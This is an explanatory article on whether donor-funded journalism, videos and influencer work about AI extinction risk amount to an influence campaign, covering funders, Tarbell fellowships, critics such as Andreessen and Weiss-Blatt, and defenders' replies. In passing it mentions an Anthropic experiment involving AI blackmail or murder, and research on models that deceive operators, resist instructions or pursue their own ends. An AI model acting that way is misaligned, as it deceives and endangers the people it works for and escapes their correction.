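# The claim that funded media about AI risk is an influence campaign

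## Who pays for media about AI risk, and what the money buys

Since 2023, some technology investors, government officials and media critics have argued that a few rich donors manufacture public fear of advanced AI by paying for journalism, videos, advocacy and research about AI catastrophe. The donors and the groups they support reply that the funding is open, that their fear is sincere, and that AI companies spend more on persuasion than they do. Both sides mostly agree on who gave what to whom.

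AI risk here usually means existential risk, or x-risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many of the donors and staff who work on it come from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do the most good they can per dollar or per hour. They also give to causes such as global health and animal welfare. "Doomer" is a name, usually hostile, for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely. An accelerationist wants AI developed faster and with few legal restraints.

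An influence campaign here means a coordinated, paid effort to change opinion or policy that hides or plays down its sponsors. Ordinary advocacy can be just as coordinated and well funded, but it is open about its sponsors. Whether funded media about AI risk is an influence campaign therefore depends on what audiences learn about the sponsors as well as how much the sponsors spend.

### The funders and their stake in AI

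Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI risk. Its co-founders are Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who chairs it. Most of its money comes from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own. The two have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy. Coefficient also funds work on malaria, farm animal welfare and biosecurity, among other causes. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Alexander Berger reported directing over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, more than double the previous figure.

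Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype, is a smaller but long-standing donor. Some of his gifts go through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which reviews applications and recommends grants. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants. Most of FLI's wealth comes from a very large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum.

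Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded the company with a promise to put safety first. It went public on November 19, 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, the Associated Press reported (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Tallinn's investment has made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz (2026, *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером*).

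*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report on Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. Moskovitz had been a non-voting observer on the company's board. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so that neither would personally profit from selling the shares. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Moskovitz told the newspaper that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

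Coefficient has since adopted a general rule about such holdings. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies whose work it thinks is useful for AI safety or biosecurity. From October 2026, its standard practice is to give any equity it receives this way directly to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The stated reason is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work credibly independent. By default, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will hold a financial interest in the companies Coefficient funds. The rule covers future equity and does not identify the nonprofit that holds the couple's Anthropic shares.

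Much more AI money may be on its way to philanthropy. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard valued at $112 billion at the offering price. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) explained that this projection assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. Stan inferred that outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on how highly investors value those companies. In an interview with Berger, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Semafor called Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and a probable main vehicle for the new giving.

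Nobody knows yet how much of this money will go to AI risk, let alone to media about it. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare are also seeking their donations. The media spending described below predates the listing.

### Journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit with a team of twelve, pays for reporters to cover AI inside established newsrooms. Its main programme is a one-year fellowship, open to journalists and to experts in relevant subjects.

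The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page describes the process for the 2027–28 group. Applicants take a work test and then interview with Tarbell. Those who pass interview with host newsrooms, so the newsrooms have a say in whom they get. In June the fellows begin a full-time remote course on the fundamentals of AI and of journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments. They meet in person for a week in August. In September each fellow starts nine months as a reporter at a host newsroom, with the possibility of another year.

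Tarbell fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and the cost of living. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years in the profession, earn $115,000 to $135,000. Past hosts include CBS News, TIME, *MIT Technology Review* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Tarbell also lists NPR, CNBC, *Fortune* and *Scientific American* as partners.

The money behind this is highly concentrated. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, runs a database called Trace that collects public records of AI safety grants. According to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* entry there, Tarbell received $25,993,457 from 11 funders between 2022 and 2026:

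| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |
| Seven smaller donors | $39,193 | under 1% |

Tallinn's latest gift, $807,000 for general support, came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in September 2026. These figures are for money received, some of which is presumably unspent.

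Tarbell is now starting to fund newsrooms directly and on a larger scale. It plans to give at least $10 million by the end of 2027 to reporting teams, investigative units, new outlets and series. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, broke the news for Semafor and described Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement". Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, named the first two recipients. NPR's Power and Influence team gets $250,000. *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly video show that Casey Newton and Kevin Roose make in partnership with NPR, gets $480,000. The two grants make up about 7% of the pledge.

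This is a big increase. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, a summary of the Semafor report, Tarbell had committed about $400,000 in grants over the previous four years, in amounts of $1,000 to $20,000. That figure evidently leaves out the fellows' salaries. The new grants will normally be $50,000 to $500,000, with a few possibly in the millions.

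Tarbell's priorities for the money extend beyond catastrophic risk. Roush listed accountability reporting on the leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI policy, incidents, explainers, the technology's transformative potential, China and the labour market. The list does not name existential risk, though a reporter could easily cover it in stories about policy or incidents.

Tarbell promises in its editorial rules to leave every decision about coverage to partner newsrooms, and it asks them to disclose its support. It also publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000, so a reader who looks up Tarbell can trace the money to Coefficient fairly easily. Someone who sees only the article will learn of Tarbell's support only if the newsroom disclosed it, and even then the notice might not mention Coefficient.

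### Online video

Coefficient also funded educational YouTube videos when it was still called Open Philanthropy. Critics focused mostly on two animation channels, whose grants had quite different purposes.

Kurzgesagt is a German studio that makes animated explainers on science and society. Accounts of its funding from Open Philanthropy often put the total at about $7.5 million. The first contract, from December 2021, was worth €2,413,800, or $2,649,936, over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* page. It paid for videos on "topics relevant to effective altruism and improving humanity's long-run future", and for translating existing videos. The second contract, from March 2022, was worth about $2,978,000. It paid for short videos for platforms such as TikTok, and only some of them were to deal with effective altruism or the long-run future,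 according to Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content* page.

The two contracts add up to $5.6 million. On an earlier version of the first page, Open Philanthropy converted the same number of euros at a different rate, which would bring the sum to $5.8 million. Anyone quoting the usual total of $7.5 million would still need to identify at least $1.7 million in further payments.

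Neither contract description mentions AI. Some of the videos may well have touched on it, since effective altruists often count AI among the threats to humanity's long-run future, and Open Philanthropy filed the contracts under global catastrophic risks. But Open Philanthropy did not state an amount for AI. It would be a mistake to count the whole sum as money for AI-risk videos, and we can't estimate a smaller share from the descriptions.

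Open Philanthropy gave the YouTube channel Rational Animations two grants totalling $285,000 in 2021 to cover animation costs for videos "about AI and AI risk" as well as rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology. It had sought applications for outreach projects that would enlarge the community of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks, so winning people over to the cause was a stated aim. In May 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the channel another $1,000,000 for the same subjects.

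The commonly quoted total of $4.3 million is too high because it counts the third award at its original size. Open Philanthropy announced that award in February 2024 as €2,740,000 (about $2,980,355) over two years, but halved it in January 2025. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* page now lists €1,370,000, or $1,495,355, which makes the corrected total about $2.8 million. Every grant description lists AI first, but none divides the money between AI and the other subjects, so these grants paid at most about $2.8 million for AI videos.

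Open Philanthropy published all of these awards, including the Kurzgesagt contracts, although it does not usually publish pages for contractor agreements. Kurzgesagt also discloses the relationship on its *Let's create together!* page, which lists Open Philanthropy as a partner alongside the European Union, the Gates Foundation and others. The studio offers an on-the-record credit there to any sponsor who covers a video's production costs. The page links the Red Cross and an EU research project to particular videos but does not do so for Open Philanthropy, so a visitor cannot tell from it which videos Open Philanthropy paid for. The grant pages for Rational Animations give the amounts and purposes but include no condition about crediting the funder on screen.

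### Paid work with influencers

A newer kind of spending pays people who already have an audience to deliver the message. The Washington Post described it in April 2026 in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The Post reported that donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade, mainly on persuading elite institutions, and that some groups now wanted to reach the general public.

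ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays creators to make or host videos about AI risk. These reach far more people than the videos on its own YouTube channel, which together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration on YouTube drew 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. Green accepted the sponsorship without adopting ControlAI's view. He told the Post that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", and pointed to unsponsored interviews in which he had aired a range of opinions.

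FLI works more like a grantmaker. It launched a digital media accelerator in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by the time of the Post's report. Its application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. Some videos backed by AI safety groups cover subjects other than extinction, such as how researchers measure AI progress or how existing systems have behaved unexpectedly.

The Frame Fellowship trained about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their output in that time to concern AI's effects on society, including job losses as well as catastrophe. At a fellowship event in Berkeley that the Post attended, Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, said his video about an Anthropic experiment flopped with "blackmail" in the title. It reached 10 million views after he changed the word to "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper.

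The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, is sometimes mentioned alongside ControlAI and FLI in discussions of influencer money, but the Post did not report Seismic paying any creators. Seismic's part in the Post's report was to supply opinion research, which found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible worries about AI, below job losses and harm to human relationships.

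ControlAI spoke to the Post about its sponsorships, and FLI advertises its accelerator on its own website, so neither group was keeping its programme secret. It is harder to establish what viewers were told. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion, and it puts a brief notice on videos that they declare. The Post's reporters called the ControlAI videos paid or sponsored but did not describe any labels on them, or on the projects that FLI funded.

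## The critics' case: a small group of donors pays for the fear

Critics of AI-risk funding first made an argument about motives and later added numbers. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the argument in June 2023 in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay on the firm's website. That December, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, published a first total of the funding.

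### Andreessen's argument from motive

Andreessen (2023) says that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each set off a moral panic, which he defines as a "social contagion" that convinces people a new technology will destroy society. He accepts that new technologies have sometimes done harm, so a panic does not prove there is nothing to fear. But he thinks panic inflates concerns that may be legitimate and makes the serious ones harder to deal with.

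Next he asks who gains from the panic, borrowing a theory from the economist Bruce Yandle without naming him. Yandle pointed out in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that people often want regulation because it protects them. Lee explained the label in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*. Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil, and bootleggers wanted it because it shut their legal competitors for a day. The bootleggers' interest might not have won the ban by itself, but the Baptists supplied a moral reason for it.

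Andreessen says AI is following a pattern in which sincere believers demand rules and cynical operators use those rules to keep out competitors. His earlier example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers wanted as a way to break up banks that were "too big to fail". He says the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger.

He then stretches the theory by writing that anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a Bootlegger too. But Yandle's bootleggers profited from the ban itself. Donors pay an AI safety researcher whether or not Congress passes anything, so the researcher is not a bootlegger in that sense. An AI company that gained from a rule shutting out its rivals would be one. The theory also doesn't require the two groups to pay each other or even talk, so even if it fit perfectly, that would not show an influence campaign.

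Andreessen says it "isn't sufficient" to identify the actors and attack their motives, and turns to their arguments. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argues that animals evolved to compete for survival, whereas AI is code that people build, own and control, and it has no goals because it is not alive. He also calls the fear unscientific and asks what hypothesis anyone could test, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close.

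Those are fair questions, and nobody can usefully confirm a forecast of extinction after the fact. But researchers can test parts of the forecast, such as whether AI systems deceive their operators or resist instructions. Andreessen's assurance that no AI system will ever have dangerous goals is as hard to falsify as the forecast.

He then questions the believers' motives after all, on the ground that their position is extreme and already calls for violence. (Some had proposed airstrikes on data centres.) He thinks three things are going on:

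- **Self-importance.** People who build AI and call it dangerous are claiming credit for how powerful it is. He compares them to Robert Oppenheimer, whose guilt over the atomic bomb struck some of his contemporaries as a boast.
- **Pay.** AI safety experts, AI ethicists and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers".
- **Membership of a cult.** AI risk has become an apocalyptic movement, with wealthy donors who until recently included Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

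He supports the cult charge by inserting AI into Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society. The fit is loose because his version covers people who expect an AI utopia as well as those who expect doom, and he himself writes that if machines took over all human labour the result would be "a material utopia".

An argument from motive can show that a warning is weak evidence. When a researcher on a grant warns of catastrophe, the warning's value as evidence depends on how much more likely the researcher would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. If the grant guarantees the warning either way, a listener should ignore it, but should not treat it as evidence that AI is safe. The motive hardly matters where the researcher offers an experiment or an argument that others can check.

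The belief may also have come before the salary, since donors who worry about AI naturally hire people who already worry about it, and those people might give the same warnings unpaid. Andreessen's own interests warrant the same skepticism. He ends the essay by saying that his firm is thrilled to back AI builders. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the firm later helped launch a political committee against AI regulation with more than $100 million.

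### Weiss-Blatt's funding maps

Andreessen mentioned donors only in passing. Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book on the public backlash against technology companies and publishes the AI Panic newsletter, makes funding maps that tally which donors pay which organisations.

Her first total appeared in Techdirt's *2023*, a review of the year's AI coverage. She used funders' websites and two public collections of grant data, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. By her count, effective altruist organisations had given half a billion dollars to work on AI existential risk since 2014. Most came from Open Philanthropy, with smaller amounts from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and FTX's Future Fund. She left out grants for work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. She called the result an "influence campaign" backed by tech billionaires.

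She works from public records, so anyone can check her work. She found many of the grants on the donors' own websites, which makes it hard to accuse the donors of hiding them. She can more plausibly say that the public never looks at those websites.

The records can also mislead. In the same article, she wrote that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's funds, but most of its wealth came from Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift. She may have used figures for a period that excluded the gift. In later work, she names Buterin among the main donors.

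Weiss-Blatt raised her total to $1.6 billion in 2024 and to $2.879 billion in October 2026, in a newsletter post called "Nearly $3 Billion". The latest figure breaks down as follows:

| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $2.034 billion | 70.7% |
| Future of Life Institute network | $486.2 million | 16.9% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $216 million | 7.5% |
| Macroscopic | $112.4 million | 3.9% |
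| Schmidt Sciences | $30 million | 1.0% |

This supports her point about concentration, since one grantmaker accounts for seven of every ten dollars. The total is a much weaker measure of money spent. It includes over $1 billion in projected commitments for 2026, which could account for most of the rise since 2024. It also includes transfers between affiliated organisations. If one organisation gives money to an affiliate that then uses it to make grants, adding up both payments counts the same dollars twice.

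Most of the money is not for media either. The Tarbell Center, Kurzgesagt and Rational Animations together received about $34.4 million by the corrected figures given earlier, or 1.2% of her total. Using the commonly quoted amounts for the two video channels would raise that to $37.8 million, or 1.3%. Excluding $1 billion of projected commitments from the total would raise the corrected share to about 1.8%.

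These percentages cover only three recipients, so none of them measures the whole media share. They leave out ControlAI's sponsorships and the Future of Life Institute's accelerator, for example. They also include videos that had nothing to do with AI.

Media grants alone can also understate how much coverage donors' money generates. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organised the May 2023 statement comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times put it in a headline, and other outlets covered it widely. According to Weiss-Blatt, Open Philanthropy had supplied over 90% of the centre's funds. A tally of media grants would miss that money, though it helped produce one of the year's biggest AI stories. This is a good reason to look beyond media grants, but it doesn't justify treating all $2.879 billion as a publicity budget.

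The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, put spending by a network centred on Coefficient at $5.9 billion, about twice Weiss-Blatt's total. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post report on the count. Coefficient funds many other causes, so the figure probably includes a lot of money unrelated to AI.

*$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, from the partisan newsletter The Dossier, criticized the journalism itself. It described Tarbell's fellows as hand-picked reporters working inside newsrooms for up to two years, and used this to explain why the press covers AI "like a horror film". Tarbell pays salaries, although the headline suggests payment per story, and it promises to leave coverage decisions to the newsrooms. To show that the money changed the coverage, someone would have to compare the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the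 same beat.

### Evidence of coordination

Concentrated funding does not by itself show that the recipients coordinate their messages. Weiss-Blatt's best evidence that some of them do is a grant from the Future of Life Institute to the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that Tristan Harris co-founded. *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) reports that the grant was for $500,000 and paid for policy work on AI and for "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk [existential risk] community".

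In a review of *The AI Doc*, a documentary that opened in cinemas in March 2026, Weiss-Blatt complains that viewers take Harris for a neutral guide without learning who funds his group. By her account, the film places Harris between the doomers and the accelerationists, gradually adopts his view, and ends with his call to action and a code for viewers to scan. The producers said that Harris approached them about generative AI after ChatGPT came out, and that his presentation persuaded them to make their next project about it.

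The wording of the grant is real evidence of coordination, since a funder paid one organisation to help make a whole community's message more consistent. Environmental groups and business lobbies also coordinate their messages, so what matters is whether the audience knows about the funding. Weiss-Blatt does not show that the grant paid for the film, or how much of the $500,000 was spent on messaging. Her objection about the audience is stronger, because a cinemagoer has no practical way to learn about the grant.

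Some of her other objections to the film don't depend on funding. For example, Connor Leahy, who is associated with ControlAI, says in the film that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. She replies that consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and employment law already apply to AI.

Weiss-Blatt also found an exception, Stop AI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. It had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, and in December 2025 she described it as a loose grassroots group without the funding that supports much of the rest of the movement. Its slogans were as bleak as anything the donors have funded, so some people evidently campaign on AI extinction without being paid to. *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) blames the spread of extinction scenarios on an extravagantly funded few and also on "a credulous media",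 whose reporters would spread the fear without being paid to.

### How the claim reached government

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used Weiss-Blatt's research to accuse a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of manufacturing public distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Fortune). He said effective altruist billionaires had reshaped the American debate with more than $1 billion in "propaganda money." As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

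Sacks went further than the research he cited. The billion dollars Weiss-Blatt counted covered efforts to study or reduce existential risk, including technical research inside AI companies, but Sacks treated the whole sum as propaganda. The poll shows that Americans are much less enthusiastic about AI than the Chinese, but the two countries also differ in their media, their politics and how people expect AI to affect their jobs. To blame the donors, Sacks would need to show that American attitudes changed when and where the money was spent.

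Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which the billionaires don't talk about. He saw hundreds of separate groups on Weiss-Blatt's map that used similar language but did not necessarily coordinate. Weiss-Blatt said the same map showed a top-down movement. A map of payments fits both descriptions, because a donor can fund many groups without telling them what to say.

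*The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, brought the claim to Germany. The foundation is close to the liberal FDP party.

In September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military, and Emil Michael, an under secretary, called its ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, suggested that the administration wanted to discredit anxiety about AI before Congress turned it into law, partly because it feared losing ground to China and hurting the stock market. The officials Forlini quoted attacked effective altruists' beliefs and offered no new evidence about funding.

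### Critics who want opposite things

Andreessen and Sacks think the fear hurts innovation. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, told the New York Post that the main consequence of "AI doomerism" would be America falling behind in the AI race. Weiss-Blatt also worries about civil liberties. In June 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a list of 28 ways to verify such a halt, including polygraphs, sting operations and monitoring what users type into AI systems. Weiss-Blatt sees these methods as the beginnings of a surveillance state.

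Other critics want more regulation of AI companies and think talk of extinction hinders it. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) was the fullest early account of this view. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for technology fellows, whom the Horizon Institute for Public Service placed in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to one Georgetown University think tank, nearly three times what the three media recipients got.

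Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also feared that licences for advanced AI would entrench the few companies able to meet the requirements, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most advanced models would impose unique costs on those companies and leave smaller developers alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it looked like "picking winners".

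Politico's reporting comes closer to showing concealment than the funding maps do. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon replied that it pursued no policy goals and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Separately, a researcher at the RAND think tank emailed a licensing proposal to a group of policy organisations and asked them to keep it "off the public internet". RAND said it was an unfinished draft. These cases involve policy staff rather than journalists or video makers, so they are evidence about influence in Washington more than about the media.

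The argument that fear helps big AI companies became common again in 2026. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, written for Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) accused AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares AI executives with tobacco executives, but considers it more likely that they noticed the story worked than that they secretly agreed to tell it.

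The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the dangers of AI. The warning did not scare investors off, but the timing doesn't show that it attracted them. A round of that size was probably under discussion before the essay came out.

The two groups of critics sometimes use the same argument. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* opposes new rules, as Andreessen does, but its reason is that only rich companies such as Anthropic could afford the safety tests Amodei wants. Both groups can be right about who gains, because a rule could slow the whole industry and still help its largest companies if it hurt their smaller rivals more. The groups disagree about the remedy, since Andreessen wants fewer restrictions on AI companies and Raji wants lawmakers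 to address the harm those companies already do.

Josh Marshall, founder of the news site Talking Points Memo, does not fit easily in either camp. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published there in October 2026, he observed that effective altruists and like-minded people are everywhere, both among those building AI and among those warning about it. Two days later, in another article there, *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, he granted that the risks might be real, but he had trouble finding anyone outside this circle to trust. A friend had sent him a RAND report on the subject, and its footnotes led overwhelmingly to the same few thinkers and the institutes around them.

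Researchers in a small field cite each other heavily whether or not anyone pays them to, so the footnotes don't show that donors bought the conclusions. But such heavy mutual citation does make it hard for an outsider to find an independent check. Marshall still agreed with the report's main recommendation, to require proof of safety before companies release new AI systems and to give public institutions a say in the decision.

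## The reply: open funding, sincere belief and larger industry spending

Defenders of the funding mostly dispute what the critics' figures prove, rather than the figures themselves.

### What the public can see

The critics' own maps show how open the funding is, and some public records are very detailed. Manifund's database lists 17 grants to Tarbell with their dates, amounts and sources, down to a $50 gift from one individual. Transformer, an AI publication that belongs to Tarbell, names Coefficient as its main funder on its *Editorial standards and ethics* page. It also promises to disclose the connection whenever it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one.

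Few readers check such pages, though, so they can miss a funder's connection to a story. *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (NBC News, 2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, which they regarded as intimidation. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and one of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), appeared in the story. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the story rather than about the reporting. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

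FLI has given Tarbell only $150,000, or 0.6% of its funding, so the gift is unlikely to have shaped the article. But readers should have known that a group in the story had helped pay the reporter. They did not learn this from Tarbell's public list of donors, and NBC disclosed it only after the company under scrutiny complained.

Journalists' own guidance mostly supports the critics here. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Ethically Navigating Editorial Relationships with Newsroom Donors* recommends that a donor-funded outlet disclose this at the bottom of every article and name any donor that a story mentions. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, says newsrooms that build AI tools with an AI company's money should tell the audience where the money originally came from, even if it passed through an intermediary. If newsrooms applied the same rule to Tarbell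 fellows, the note under an article would name Coefficient as well as Tarbell.

A disclosure can be short. The Washington Post's article about AI-risk influencers, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, mentions in one sentence that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.

### The editorial firewall

Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the centre has a strict editorial firewall and "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Such a firewall bars funders from choosing, seeing or changing the journalism they pay for. People at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, said that their own editors supervise the fellows, but none would discuss it on the record. Coefficient's communications director, Naina Bajekal, said that Coefficient is not involved in coverage decisions either.

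The fellows' work gives some support to these assurances. Tani found that they had written some positive stories about AI and others that criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The criticism of Anthropic is the better evidence, because the couple who provide most of Coefficient's money were early investors in that company. Tani reported no case of a donor changing a story.

However, a funder that chooses the reporters may not need to change their stories. Tarbell screens and trains its fellows before they start work, and the firewall covers only what happens after that. Tarbell says it selects for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", but people who worry about AI may sincerely see worry as a sign of understanding.

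AI safety is a small field, so a person who funds reporting on it may also be a source for that reporting. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell in a review on Manifund, partly because several of its journalists had contacted him for articles. He wrote that they had read the research, made fewer errors than most reporters and asked critical questions. They had contacted him before he became a donor, so he did not buy their attention, but a fellow who interviews him now is interviewing someone who helps fund the fellowship.

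The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows to try to show the effect of selection, and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. Its examples included chatbots that might encourage self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy that data centres use. Only one example, models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, comes close to existential risk. Most of the others are the kind of present-day harm that Deborah Raji feared talk of extinction would push aside. The Examiner gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who presumably also write often about safety and regulation.

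The Examiner made a stronger point about money. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before announcing major layoffs in October 2025, and Tarbell's class grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. If a newsroom is cutting staff and someone else pays for an AI reporter, AI will get a larger share of its reporting. The donors will then have influenced which subjects it covers, even if every fellow is fair and no donor interferes with an article.

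Tani thought editors might want to be cautious about taking reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view. Semafor, where Tani works, had taken a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025 but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

*PBS NewsHour Weekend* faced this problem when it took money from the Arnold Foundation for reporting on public pensions, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. WNET, the station responsible, said the foundation had never directed the reporting or tried to, but admitted misapplying the guidelines. Under PBS's "perception test", producers should avoid even the appearance that a funder has influenced them. By that standard, a newsroom can be wrong to take money even if a firewall keeps the funder from influencing its reporting.

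### Belief before money

Some people in the movement find the suspicion about their motives baffling. OpenAI subpoenaed groups including Encode, a small nonprofit that works on AI policy. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Encode's Nathan Calvin, who thought the company could not believe Encode was made up of people "who just, like, actually care about this". OpenAI's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the company was trying to expose conflicts of interest.

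Matthew Adelstein told Roytburg that even AI developers see a few percent chance that AI could cause human extinction, and that a risk does not become less serious because some wealthy people agree that it is serious. His logic is right, and some prominent people came to believe in the risk without donors' money. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had worked there for a decade, and the company had good reason to want AI to look safe.

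The people who take the money also disagree with each other. Roytburg pointed out that some effective altruist groups want to pause the development of advanced AI, while Open Philanthropy paid for safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that a pause would restrict. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices, told the Post that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies".

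Coefficient's AI policy staff say that their grantees often contradict each other and sometimes campaign for opposite policies. They say they have funded hundreds of people who reject a basic premise of their work, including some who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk. By their account, most of their AI money goes to training people and to research, because they are unsure which dangers are the worst and what would reduce them. They turn down the vast majority of the proposals they see, and warn outsiders against guessing why. All this is hard to reconcile with the idea that the funder dictates a single message.

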